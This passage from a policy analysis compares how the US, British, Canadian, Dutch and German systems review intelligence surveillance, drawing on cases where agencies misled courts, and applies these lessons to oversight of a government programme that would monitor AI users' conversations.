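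The partial approval concerned a proposed new class of acts that would otherwise be illegal. The minister had not explained how some of those acts would stay within the statute's limits, or how they might affect universities, the press and democratic institutions. An AI monitoring agency could easily make the same omission if it asked to monitor "high-risk research use" of a model without considering the academics and journalists among the users.

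Noël also made 33 remarks, which are comments on legal or factual problems that do not change the decision. For example, he had recommended telling users of federal computer systems more clearly that the government might collect their personal information for cybersecurity. The agencies adopted the recommendation, although remarks are not binding.

This system is cheap. The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report* records that the office had 4.5 full-time staff, spent about C$1.6 million, and delivered every decision within the legal deadline. In *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key*, Wark approves of keeping the office small, because the commissioner only has to make sure that decision-makers got it right and doesn't need a large staff for a deeper search.

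That seems right when the likely mistake is a gap in the minister's reasoning. It would be riskier for AI monitoring, where the evidence itself may be wrong. If a flawed benchmark wrongly indicates that a model is dangerous, a minister who relies on it can reach a reasonable conclusion from a false premise. A reviewer with only the minister's file and a few staff would probably approve that conclusion.

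### The Dutch review board

The Dutch board, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), has three members. Two have long experience in the judiciary, and the third is a technical expert. When a minister permits the civilian service, the AIVD, or the military one, the MIVD, to use an intrusive power, the board checks five conditions:

- The service needs to use the power.
- The harm is not out of proportion to the purpose.
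- No less intrusive power would achieve the same result.
- The operation is as targeted as possible.
- The request meets the law's formal requirements.

If the board finds the permission unlawful, the service cannot go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, and the board reviews every renewal, so it has reviewed some operations repeatedly for years.

In 2025 the board assessed 4,615 requests and found 206 (4.5%) unlawful, up from 3.6% the year before. The services narrowed or corrected nearly 70% of the rejected requests and then got them approved. The remaining 60 (1.3% of all requests) were either not resubmitted or not approved on a later attempt.

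These figures are much higher than Britain's, but the two countries count refusals differently. A British commissioner can ask for changes before deciding, and if the applicant makes them, no refusal appears in the statistics. The Dutch board can also ask questions first, but it records a rejection even when the service later fixes the request.

Some of the Dutch rejections were for carelessness, such as missing information. TIB counts more than a quarter of the AIVD's rejections and about 15% of the MIVD's as avoidable. It links them partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking, which can leave the independent reviewer to do that work instead.

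Other rejections involved disagreements of principle, notably over "non-targets". These are people or companies that the services do not consider a threat but that may hold information about someone who is. The board accepts operations against non-targets in some circumstances but requires a stronger justification. An AI developer would often be a non-target, because the agency would want the developer's records about a user and would not suspect the developer itself.

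### Can approval keep up with technical operations?

A common complaint about prior approval is that technical operations change faster than anyone can approve them. TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament that the Dutch services found their 2017 intelligence law a hindrance for this reason. The government argued that state hackers move between servers so quickly that a service waiting for new permission can lose track of them.

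A temporary law followed on 1 July 2024, mainly for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. For several powers, it replaced the board's prior check with supervision by a separate oversight committee, the CTIVD, during and after the operation. It gave the CTIVD binding powers on some points and let ministers appeal the board's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

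The early results do not show that prior approval was generally too slow. The board dealt with about 96% of all requests within a week of the minister's permission, though a week can be far too long when the services are following a hacker who changes servers overnight. The services used the emergency procedure, which lets them start before the board decides, in only 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 4.8% in 2024. They invoked the temporary law in only 70 requests, or 1.5%. That count understates the law's effect, since some steps no longer go to the board, but it is still low for a change that was supposed to remove a serious obstacle.

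Some of the new delay came from the right to appeal. According to TIB, it used to state the specific problem when it rejected a request, but now it has to set out every legal element in case a minister appeals. This has made approval take longer for several operations. In one case, a service asked to renew a years-old operation under the temporary law, and the board saw that it would have to refuse. The board suggested filing the request under the 2017 law instead, so that the operation would not stop during an appeal, and then approved it immediately.

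The only appeal in 2025 gives the critics a better argument. The board had to judge a technical system from a description, and it misunderstood how much the permission covered and how the service would reduce the data it collected. The defence minister won the appeal because of these mistakes, which the board could have avoided by speaking to the engineers before deciding. The board's expertise helped in a different case, where it rejected a hacking request because the military service had left out technical risks that the board already knew about.

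Relaxing prior control also had a drawback. Before intercepting internet cables, the services sample traffic to see which streams might be useful. The 2017 law required them to justify sampling each customer channel, but the temporary law removed that requirement, and in 2025 they sampled more streams of more kinds. The board accepts that cable interception can be useful but says it seems to have produced too little relevant information so far for the volume of data collected.

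It is too early for a firm verdict on the law. The government's December 2025 review relied on interviews inside the two services for its account of the law's effects, and the board thought nobody could yet give a complete picture. The Dutch experience so far supports moving some technical steps to live supervision, but gives much less reason to let an agency choose new targets without approval.

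In AI monitoring, a reviewer could approve access to the accounts of a group suspected of using a model to attack hospitals. If the same people opened a new account, the agency could add it at once and notify a supervisor the same day. The supervisor could order the agency to stop accessing the account and delete the data. The agency would need a new approval to add everyone who asks the model similar questions.

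Splitting the two kinds of control between separate bodies has been awkward. The board and the committee increasingly work on the same operations, and before the temporary law they had no express permission to share their findings. Both want a single body with binding powers, and the government plans to change the system in a new law expected in summer 2028.

### Germany's Independent Control Council

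Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepts communications between foreigners abroad on a large scale. On 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court held that the constitution's protection of private telecommunications covers them too, and it gave parliament until the end of 2021 to rewrite the law (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). Because the people affected would rarely learn of the interception and could not sue, the court required strong independent control to compensate.

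The court required two kinds of control, according to the bill the federal government proposed in response (Bundesregierung, 2020). A court-like body must be able to make final decisions on the main steps of the surveillance. An administrative body must also be able to check the legality of any part of the process on its own initiative, including by random sampling.

Germany's parliament gave both judicial approval and inspection to the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. The head of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, orders an operation, and judges from two of the country's highest federal courts check that it is lawful before it starts. The council's administrative arm can then inspect what the BND does. An AI monitoring law could copy this combination, because staff who inspect a live data feed can tell the judges how it works before they next decide whether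 to renew approval.

*Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, a paper from the think tank interface, points out, however, that the council's remit covers only the BND's technical collection, namely strategic interception abroad and hacking of foreigners' systems abroad. It calls on parliament to extend the remit to other ways of gathering and processing intelligence.

An agency can also use the existence of a specialised reviewer as a reason to refuse access to other overseers. Germany's data protection commissioner wanted to see the orders for hacking operations that had supplied data to a BND database. The BND refused, and the Chancellery, which oversees it, cited the council's primacy. In March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court held that the commissioner could not sue for access, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access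 to BND information*. The court did not decide how responsibilities are divided between the commissioner and the council. If an AI monitoring law creates a new reviewer, it should state that existing privacy regulators keep their access.

### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

The European Court of Human Rights set minimum standards for bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). They apply to Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, though not to the United States or Canada. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged the British system that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, under which a minister could approve bulk interception alone. The court did not forbid bulk interception. It required safeguards from the start of an operation to its end:

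- A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its purpose and scope. This body does not have to be a court.
- An independent authority must supervise the operation while it runs.
- An independent body must be able to review it afterwards, and to order the agency to stop unlawful interception and destroy the data. People should be able to use this review without first proving that the agency intercepted their messages.

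The court found that the old British system violated the right to private life in three ways. No independent body authorised the warrants. The applications did not describe the categories of selectors, which are the search terms and identifiers used to pick messages out of the intercepted traffic. Analysts could also use selectors linked to a particular person without separate internal approval. The double lock, which Parliament had adopted by the time of the judgment, fixes the lack of independent authorisation.

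Most of this could apply to a government programme that scans AI users' conversations. The agency would filter a very large number of conversations, people would read the ones the filter picked out, and the agency would keep or share some of them. An independent body should approve the purpose and the types of filter at the start, and searches for a named user should need separate approval. The filter would often be a classifier. The reviewer would learn little about it from a category name such as "biological weapons" and would also need to know how often it flags innocent people.

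Other parts of the judgment depend on how interception works. The court wanted the authorising body to know which cables or routes an agency would probably intercept, which has no direct equivalent when a developer hands over its own logs. It also considered that the intrusion increased in stages, because an agency discards most intercepted traffic before anyone examines it. A developer's logs are already complete, readable and sorted by account, so obtaining them could be a serious intrusion from the start.

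The later judgment in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) may be closer to the AI case. The court found a violation where Russian law made messaging services store the contents of everyone's messages for six months and give the security services access. A European law that made AI developers keep every conversation would face a similar challenge. The court has not ruled on chatbot conversations. The Convention restricts governments, so it would not directly cover a developer that scans conversations for its own safety purposes.

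### What each system tends to miss

The FISA court issued three Section 702 orders in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025*), while the Dutch board assessed nearly 100 requests a week. A reviewer who makes three or fourteen decisions a year can study each one at length, but each decision covers a whole programme or class of activity.

| | FISA court | Britain | Canada | Netherlands | Germany |
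|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge | Minister, then Judicial Commissioner | Minister, then Intelligence Commissioner | Minister, then three-member board | Head of the BND, then judges |
| Who is heard | Government, sometimes an amicus | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Standard of review | Compliance with the statute and the Constitution | Judicial review of necessity and proportionality | Reasonableness of the minister's conclusions | Five legal conditions | Legality of the order |
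| Technical help | Mostly legal staff; technical amici possible | Panel of outside experts | Small office | A technical member and advisers | Administrative arm with inspectors |
| Power to impose conditions | Yes | Mainly approves or refuses | For foreign datasets; otherwise approves or refuses, in whole or part | Approves or refuses, with remarks | Confirms or rejects |
| Speed | Draft due seven days ahead; normally 30 days for a yearly programme | No general deadline for ordinary warrants | Normally 30 days | Within a week in about 96% of cases | Before the operation starts |

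In all five systems, the reviewer normally hears only the government's side. Requiring a minister's approval as well does not change that, because the minister has usually heard only from the agency.

The FISA court is most likely to miss a bad choice of target within an approved programme. The Canadian commissioner is most likely to miss an error that never appeared in the minister's file. The German council cannot correct abuses outside its remit. The Dutch board examines individual operations closely, but it must rely on another body to check whether the services kept to what it approved.

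A commissioner can approve every warrant correctly without learning where the data ends up. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reported that Britain's latest inspection findings showed GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and other devices, some of which may contain data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. GCHQ described this as a record-keeping problem and said it had fixed it.

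The same inspection report covered a more troubling mistake, in which GCHQ wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism because an unusual internet application made its method for finding suspects unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took biometric data. The commissioner's office concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, so a reviewer reading the original request for approval probably could not have either.

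A classifier that scans AI conversations could fail in the same way with an unfamiliar group of users, such as novelists or security researchers. The reviewer could limit the harm by first approving only a short trial, and by forbidding the agency to act against anyone on the classifier's score alone.

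## Testing the monitoring agency's own briefings

A reviewer who hears only from the monitoring agency gets most of the facts from the organisation asking for permission. The agency chooses what goes into the file, describes its own systems and reports its own mistakes. Judges in the United States, Canada and Britain have found that agencies gave them false or incomplete accounts, and in most of these cases the judges could not have discovered the problem from the papers they had.

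### The duty of candour

Courts deal with this problem mainly through the duty of candour. A party that a judge hears alone must volunteer the facts that count against its case, because no opponent is present to raise them. Answering the judge's questions honestly is not enough, since the judge may not know what to ask. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly require a lawyer in an ex parte hearing to tell the court every material fact the lawyer knows, whether or not it helps the client.

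An agency that applies to monitor someone has to disclose innocent explanations for what it saw, doubts about its sources, and legal problems with how it got its information. The duty continues after approval. Under the FISA court's rules, the government must write to the judge immediately if it discovers that it misstated or left out a material fact.

Suppose an agency applies to read the conversations of 200 users because a classifier flagged them for asking about a dangerous pathogen. A candid agency would mention in its application that the classifier often flags biology students, that the developer has already closed half the accounts, and that one of the agency's own analysts thinks the users' questions are harmless.

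The official who signs the application usually didn't build the classifier or read the conversations. Candour also requires asking the people who did, because an official who doesn't ask can mislead a court without meaning to.

### What the NSA told the FISA court

#### The alert list

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's orders for the bulk phone records programme, NSA analysts could search the records only for numbers they had specific reasons to connect with terrorism. The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts and compared it with the incoming records every day. It told the court that every foreign number on the list had met the required standard, but the court's *Order* of 2 March 2009 states that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had official approval in January 2009.

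The false description first appeared in a report of August 2006, and the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report. The agency lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but the people who knew the system did not correct the description. An NSA witness then affirmed the report before a judge. The agency later admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

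The court learned of the problem from a government notice in January 2009. The NSA then conducted its own review and found a second tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since 2006. In a separate incident, 31 analysts had unknowingly searched the records during five days in April 2008, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA changed its software to make analysts confirm that they wanted access, but improper searches continued.

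In a memorandum to the court, the US government (2009) admitted the inaccuracies but argued that, because of its repairs, the court did not need to change its order. The court disagreed. It let the NSA keep collecting records but stopped analysts from searching them without permission in each case, except to counter an imminent threat to life. It also demanded a sworn statement that the NSA had tested its technical fixes and that they worked.

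A judge reading the NSA's reports could not have found the error, because each report matched the one before. An inspector with access to the alert list could have found it quickly by counting how many of the numbers had an approval.

#### Bundled emails

The NSA also collects internet traffic as it crosses the large carriers' networks. Several emails can travel as one bundle, for instance when a web page displays someone's inbox. If one of them mentions a target's address, the NSA may collect the whole bundle, including messages between Americans who have nothing to do with the target.

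The government first admitted this to the court in a letter of 2 May 2011, twelve days after it began filing that year's request to renew the programme, according to emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013). Judge John Bates wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court had been led to believe", Truthdig's *Judge Calls Out Feds for Repeated ‘Misrepresentation’ in Secret FISA Court* reported. He counted this as the third substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme in less than three years. One of the others concerned the phone records, and the government blacked out the other before publishing the opinion, according to Mother Jones' *Court Slams NSA for “Third Instance in Less Than Three Years”* (2013).

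According to Lawfare, the court spent the next five months getting answers through written submissions, staff meetings and a hearing. In October it held that the NSA's rules for handling some of the bundles violated both the statute and the Constitution. The government tightened the rules, including a ban on searching this traffic for a known American's name or address, and the court approved the revised rules in November.

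The court probably could not have found this problem without an engineer. An engineer might have asked, at the start of the programme, how small a piece of traffic the NSA's equipment could collect separately.

#### Forbidden searches

NSA analysts then broke the ban on searching for Americans. The agency's inspector general and its compliance office had both reviewed these searches, but the government did not mention this at a hearing on 4 October 2016 about renewing the programme. It told the court about the reviews on 24 October, two days before the court's deadline for a decision. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the omission on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

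She postponed her decision twice because the agency still didn't know how many improper searches it had made. Its reviews had left out some systems because they didn't connect to the NSA's tool for auditing searches. Other systems searched the restricted data automatically unless the analyst remembered to opt out. In March 2017 the government stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice that had produced the most troublesome bundles, and the court approved the narrower programme in April.

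The judge's power to withhold approval evidently gave the government a strong reason to fix the problem once she knew about it. But she had no search logs of her own, so she depended on the NSA's internal reviews and on the government's willingness to disclose them.

The government itself reported all three problems, and a reviewer should want agencies to keep doing this. A court that treated every such report as a scandal might receive fewer of them. But *FISA Violations*, a compilation by critics of the programme, points out that the court has to rely on the government to report its own violations, and judges have repeatedly complained that the reports came late.

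### The Carter Page applications

An inspector general can find errors that an agency has not reported by reading its files and questioning its staff. The best-known American example concerns Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI obtained four successive FISA orders to monitor him in 2016 and 2017. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), later examined the applications.

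In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (2023), Horowitz told a House subcommittee that his office had found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven of them in the first application. They occurred mainly because FBI investigators had not given all the relevant information to the Justice Department lawyers who prepared the applications. For example, the investigators did not disclose that Page had previously reported to another government agency. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email from that agency to state that Page was not a source, according to Georgetown Law's summary of a December 2019 court order.

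The judges could not have found this alone, because the contrary evidence was in government files that nobody showed them. The FBI's "Woods Procedures" were supposed to prevent such errors. Since 2001, they had required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application.

To learn whether the Page case was typical, Horowitz's office checked 29 other applications and found that agents had broken the procedures in all of them. The Justice Department then reported 209 errors in these applications to the court, four of which it considered material. Horowitz's office found over 200 more statements that the files did not properly support, though officials later located the support elsewhere. It also found that 183 of more than 7,000 applications had a missing or incomplete file. Supervisors were supposed to check the files, but usually left no evidence of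 doing so except a signature.

FBI and Department of Justice officials told the court that many of these errors were typos or similarly minor. The FBI also argued that none of them affected the validity of an order, and the Washington Examiner's *FBI review indicates Carter Page FISA was especially problematic* concluded that the Page case was an outlier. That view has some support, since four material errors in 29 applications is a much lower rate than 17 significant errors in the four Page applications.

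But the two counts measure different things, because checking a statement against its supporting document can catch a wrong date but not a fact that agents left out. Omissions were a large part of the problem in the Page applications. An auditor of AI monitoring should therefore read the agency's whole case file for some applications and look for evidence the agency should have given the reviewer.

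### Canada's unlawful sources

Canada's Federal Court ruled in 2020 that the security service, CSIS, had breached its duty of candour when it applied for counter-terrorism warrants. Global News reported that some of CSIS's information probably came from illegal activities, including paying thousands of dollars to informants who were themselves active in terrorism. Government lawyers had warned CSIS that these operations carried a high legal risk, but nobody told the court.

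According to a later decision on the Federal Court of Appeal's website, Justice Simon Noël, now Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, had identified the issue in one case. CSIS then identified other affected applications, and three judges considered them together. Noël could probably identify the issue because it was a legal question. A judge who reads that a service paid a terrorist can ask whether the payment was lawful without inspecting a computer system.

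Justice Patrick Gleeson, who wrote the 2020 ruling, saw a troubling pattern going back years, according to iNFOnews' *Judge calls for review after CSIS fails to flag info*. He recommended an external review, including of how government lawyers advise CSIS. Lawfare reported that CSIS had by then set up a unit to make sure its staff understood what they had to disclose. The government appealed in October 2020 (paNOW, *Trudeau government appeals ruling that spy service breached duty to court*, 2020), so anyone citing the ruling as law would also need the appeal judgment.

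### MI5's false evidence

In 2022 the British government went to court to stop the BBC from broadcasting a story about X, an MI5 agent accused of being a dangerous extremist and misogynist. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*, an MI5 director known as Witness A said the service had neither confirmed nor denied to journalists that X was its agent. This was false, because an MI5 officer had confirmed to a BBC reporter by phone that X was an agent.

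The BBC had a recording of a call that proved MI5's witness had misled three courts. After this came out in February 2025, MI5 apologised and accepted that the witness had done so, according to Centre for Women's Justice's *MI5 misled multiple courts about informant who abused women* (2025). The centre represents X's former girlfriend, known as Beth, who had brought a separate claim about his abuse of her. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *BETH v Security Service* (2025) recounts that the tribunal ruled in her case in June 2024 that MI5 could keep refusing to confirm or deny that X was an agent.

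In *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025), three senior judges in the Divisional Court considered the false evidence and were not satisfied with MI5's inquiries into what had gone wrong. UK Human Rights Blog's *False evidence, procedurally deficient investigation, and warning bells for contempt* (2025) called those inquiries procedurally deficient. The BBC had argued that the government's former chief lawyer, who carried out an external review, did not speak to two crucial witnesses. The judges recommended a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, as IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Office* (2025) noted on the day of the judgment.

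The courts could not have found this error from MI5's papers. It came out because the opposing party had taken part in the conversation and kept its own evidence. An AI developer could expose a similar error if its engineers attended a government test and kept the logs.

### How a reviewer can find things out for itself

To check an agency's claims, a reviewer needs people who understand the agency's systems. Permanent technical staff learn over several years how an agency stores and searches its data, and can tell when this year's explanation differs from last year's. Hiring them will be hard because AI developers pay much more. But even two or three engineers could ask questions that a lawyer wouldn't think to ask.

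Britain also uses outside experts. The Investigatory Powers Act requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how changes in technology affect surveillance powers and how agencies can use those powers while intruding less on privacy. A panel can attract specialists who would not take a full-time government job. It is better suited to general questions, such as how reliably classifiers detect dangerous requests, than to applications that need a decision within days.

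Many suitable experts will have worked for a developer or an intelligence agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing. A reviewer's experts should follow similar rules, which should also cover moves to and from the monitoring agency.

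Staff and experts can do little if they see only what the agency sends them. The reviewer should have direct, read-only access to the agency's systems, so that the reviewer's staff can choose which searches to check without telling the agency in advance. An inspector who relies on the agency's search log will still miss any tool the log does not cover, as the NSA's reviewers did in 2016. Inspectors should therefore start with a list of every tool that can reach the data. They could test the list by planting a dummy record and seeing which tools can find it.

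Visits show how people use the systems. An inspector can pick an analyst at random and ask them to run an ordinary search and explain which data it covers. The 31 NSA analysts who didn't know they were searching phone records would have failed that test. After the MI5 case, the president of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal called for unannounced inspections to check whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025).

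### Checking a claim about an AI model

Much of the evidence for AI monitoring will be test results. Suppose an agency asks for a developer's usage logs, claiming that a new model can break into a hospital's computer network. The reviewer should ask for five things before relying on that claim.

| What to ask for | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| The test conditions | Testers switched off the safeguards, gave the model hints, or attacked a practice network with no defenders |
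| A comparison with existing tools | An older model or free hacking software does equally well |
| The error range | The agency made too few attempts to be confident |
| Contrary results | The model failed other tests, or some of the agency's staff disagreed |
| A rerun by someone else | The result depends on the agency's own setup or scoring |

**Test conditions** affect what the result can justify. If testers switched off the safeguards, the test shows what someone who stole the model could do, which may justify stricter security at the developer. It shows little about what an ordinary customer could do, so it is a weak reason to read customers' conversations. The reviewer should also ask how much time, money and human help the model had.

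Without a comparison to older tools, a reviewer cannot tell how much danger the new model adds. The dispute over the Commerce Department's June directive was largely about this point. The agency should give the older tools the same time and help as the new model, or the comparison will exaggerate the difference.

The error range is often large because good hacking tests are slow and expensive, which limits the number of attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its measured success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%. A model that fails all 10 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 25%.

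These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the situation the agency is worried about. A hundred attempts on one practice network give a good estimate for that network, but the estimate may not apply to a real hospital with different software and people watching for intruders.

To find **contrary results**, the reviewer needs a list of every test the agency ran, including the ones it abandoned. If an agency runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If it reports only the test that raised the alarm, it can mislead the reviewer without stating anything false. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information about AI evaluations rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. They are writing about companies, but an agency seeking new powers may be tempted to do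 the same.

Rerunning a test is the strongest check, but it takes the most time. The people repeating it should have access to the same model and tools, and should score the results before they learn the agency's score. If there isn't time to repeat everything, they should repeat the test whose result the application depends on.

Even a thorough check will leave some doubt. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They think the top two are not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. If an approval is based on a weakness that the developer later fixes, the agency should have to tell the reviewer, who can then reconsider the approval.

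### When the agency wrote the test and keeps it secret

Checking a briefing is harder when the agency designed and classified the benchmark, as the NSA can under Executive Order 14409. Outsiders can't examine the benchmark, so the people best placed to answer a reviewer's doubts are the ones who wrote it, and they may have made a mistake in good faith.

The agency has good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them, and the tasks might show attackers how to exploit real software. But these reasons apply much less to the rules for interpreting the scores. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that American export rules have long published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping the government's assessment methods secret. She wants the government to publish the kinds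 of capability that bring a model under review and the standard of evidence, and to give developers written reasons with only narrow redactions.

The reviewer's cleared experts should see the whole benchmark, including the scoring rules. They could start by running it on older models whose abilities are well known. If a model scores above the threshold but outside researchers consider it harmless, either the benchmark is wrong or the researchers missed something, and the agency should have to explain which. The agency should fix the threshold in writing before it tests a new model, so that it can't choose one to fit the result.

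A second team, not involved in writing the benchmark, could build a small set of new tasks to measure the same ability. If the model does well on the agency's tasks but badly on the new ones, the reviewer should be cautious about a broad claim. The Commerce Department's testing centre has relevant skills, but its closeness to the White House makes it a doubtful choice to check the executive branch's claims. An allied government's institute or a cleared university laboratory would be more independent, provided the agency did not pick it.

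Sometimes the agency will refuse to let anyone repeat a test because the details are too sensitive. The reviewer should then give the result less weight and approve less intrusive monitoring, such as an order to preserve logs without reading them. Otherwise agencies would have a reason to classify their weakest evidence.

### When regular briefings win the reviewer over

A reviewer who follows this advice will spend a lot of time with the monitoring agency's staff, who are often knowledgeable, likeable and worried about real dangers. The reviewer will not meet the users whose conversations the agency wants to read. After years of secret briefings on attacks and near misses, there is a risk that the reviewer will begin to share the staff's view of what is normal, even if everyone acts in good faith.

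In September 2009, after the court in the phone records dispute had restricted access to the records, three of its judges attended a demonstration, apparently at the NSA. According to emptywheel's *John Bates Intervened in the Phone Dragnet Problems*, the NSA presented the information in the context of a current operation against a possible threat to the United States. A possible attack distracts from the question of whether an agency is following the rules, though the judges had good reason to see the system and the post does not show that the presentation changed their minds.

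Reviewers should therefore record the agency's briefings. A full transcript, kept secret if necessary, lets a later judge or auditor check what the agency promised. In 2009, the FISA court could quote the transcript of the 2006 hearing at which the NSA's witness had affirmed the false report. Reviewers should also log phone calls and informal meetings, since the agency may otherwise make its most persuasive arguments there.

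It also helps if the reviewer's staff send written questions before a briefing, including those the agency would rather avoid, such as which tests the model failed and which analysts disagreed. A named official who knows the system should sign each answer. In 2006, this requirement would have forced someone at the NSA to admit that nobody understood the whole system, although it would not have prevented the NSA's error. Any description of a current threat should be given in a separate session, unless the threat is part of the application.

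Rotating reviewers brings in people who have not yet accepted the agency's assumptions, but it also loses expertise. A new engineer may need a year to learn the systems, and an agency can exploit a reviewer who doesn't remember last year's answers. Staggered terms of five to seven years would limit both the loss of expertise and the drift toward the agency's assumptions. Reviewers should also regularly hear from people outside the agency, including developers, independent security researchers and, where the court appoints one, a lawyer who argues against the government.

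## Appointing counsel to argue against the government

A lawyer whose job is to oppose the monitoring agency can raise objections that the agency has no reason to mention and the judge may not think of. The FISA court appoints amici for this purpose. British and Canadian courts use special advocates, who represent someone excluded from a hearing. The US Data Protection Review Court, which decides complaints by Europeans and some other foreigners about American surveillance, also uses special advocates.

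### Amici in the FISA court

Congress created the amicus role in the USA Freedom Act of 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks. The presiding judges keep a list of people eligible for security clearances. If a judge thinks an application involves a novel or significant interpretation of the law, the court must appoint someone from the list or find that an appointment is not appropriate. It can also appoint an amicus in any other case.

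ODNI describes amici as experts who offer arguments for privacy and civil liberties, or information about intelligence collection and technology. They do not represent the people under surveillance.

Congress strengthened the requirement in April 2024. The court must now appoint one or more amici for every Section 702 review unless it finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. If it appoints any, it must rule within 60 days of receiving the government's submission.

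Appointments are still rare. The FISA court and its Court of Review made seven appointments of five people in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The FISA court received 352 applications that year, not counting the yearly Section 702 certifications. The office counts each person appointed in a case separately, so fewer than seven cases may have had an amicus. The courts did not reject an amicus as inappropriate or too slow in any case that year.

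By statute, amici can see the application, relevant precedents and any other material the judge considers relevant to their task, but they cannot search the agency's files. They also have no right to appeal and cannot make the judge refer a legal question to the Court of Review. The Intercept (2015) called the role fairly limited when the court chose its first amicus, Preston Burton, a defence lawyer who had represented accused spies.

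### What the amici have achieved

The amici's clearest success came in 2018. Congress had just required agencies to record each search term used to look for Americans in Section 702 data. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The amici argued that this broke the new law, and Judge James Boasberg agreed. He also adopted their suggestion that agents write down why a search was justified before reading the messages it found. The Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

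David Kris, another amicus and a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, examined the reforms the FBI planned after the Carter Page affair. He told the court in January 2020 that they were insufficient. In March, Boasberg ordered further changes and barred officials from preparing surveillance applications if they were under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on earlier ones.

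The court has also rejected amici's arguments. In 2015 Amy Jeffress argued that the FBI should not be able to search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan approved the rules allowing these searches but ordered the FBI to report whenever one led its staff to read Americans' information. In 2016 the Court of Review rejected Marc Zwillinger's argument that the government needed a full surveillance order to collect digits that people dial after a call connects, which can include bank PINs.

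The effect of amici is harder to judge in two cases the government lost in early 2025. ODNI (2025) reported that the court had appointed an amicus before it refused to approve a classified FBI technique in January. Jeffress and another lawyer, Kirby Mayo, served as amici in the drug certification case, in which the court found the NSA's and CIA's rules inadequate. The amici may have helped persuade the judges, but judges also refuse applications when no amicus takes part.

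In March 2025 the same two amici took part in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's review of the other three certifications, and the court approved all three. The court had told the amici which questions to address, including what limits would make the rules adequate if the amici found them deficient. Assigning questions focuses the argument, but a judge who misses a problem will not ask an amicus about it.

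The court did not appoint an amicus for any of the four Carter Page applications, which raised no obvious new legal question. Congress designed the amicus system for disputes about law, and a lawyer who saw only the applications could not have known what the FBI had left out.

### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

Britain created special advocates in 1997, a year after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation on security grounds had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. Canada introduced special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure for detaining and deporting non-citizens in which only the judge could test the secret evidence.

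Special advocates can talk freely with the excluded person until they read the secret material. After that, they need the court's permission to communicate about the case, because even an innocent question could reveal what is in the file. In Britain the government can see the proposed message and object to it, which discourages advocates from seeking permission.

This rule prevents the advocate from consulting the person most likely to know an innocent explanation. If a secret report says that a man met an extremist on 4 May, he may be able to prove that he was in hospital that day, but the advocate cannot ask him about the date.

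Courts partly make up for this by giving the excluded person a summary, which British lawyers call a gist. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the evidence stays secret. These orders could restrict where suspects lived and whom they met. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that this minimum disclosure is not required in every type of case. Canadian judges must give the person a summary that leaves them reasonably informed of the case against them.

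Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that these procedures were inherently unfair. Parliament nevertheless extended them to ordinary civil claims in 2013.

A gist would work well for an AI developer. The agency could tell the company that its model had performed well at breaking into industrial control systems, without revealing the test. The company could then explain that the version tested lacked the model's safeguards. But a gist cannot help users who do not know that the agency is asking for their conversations.

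### The Data Protection Review Court

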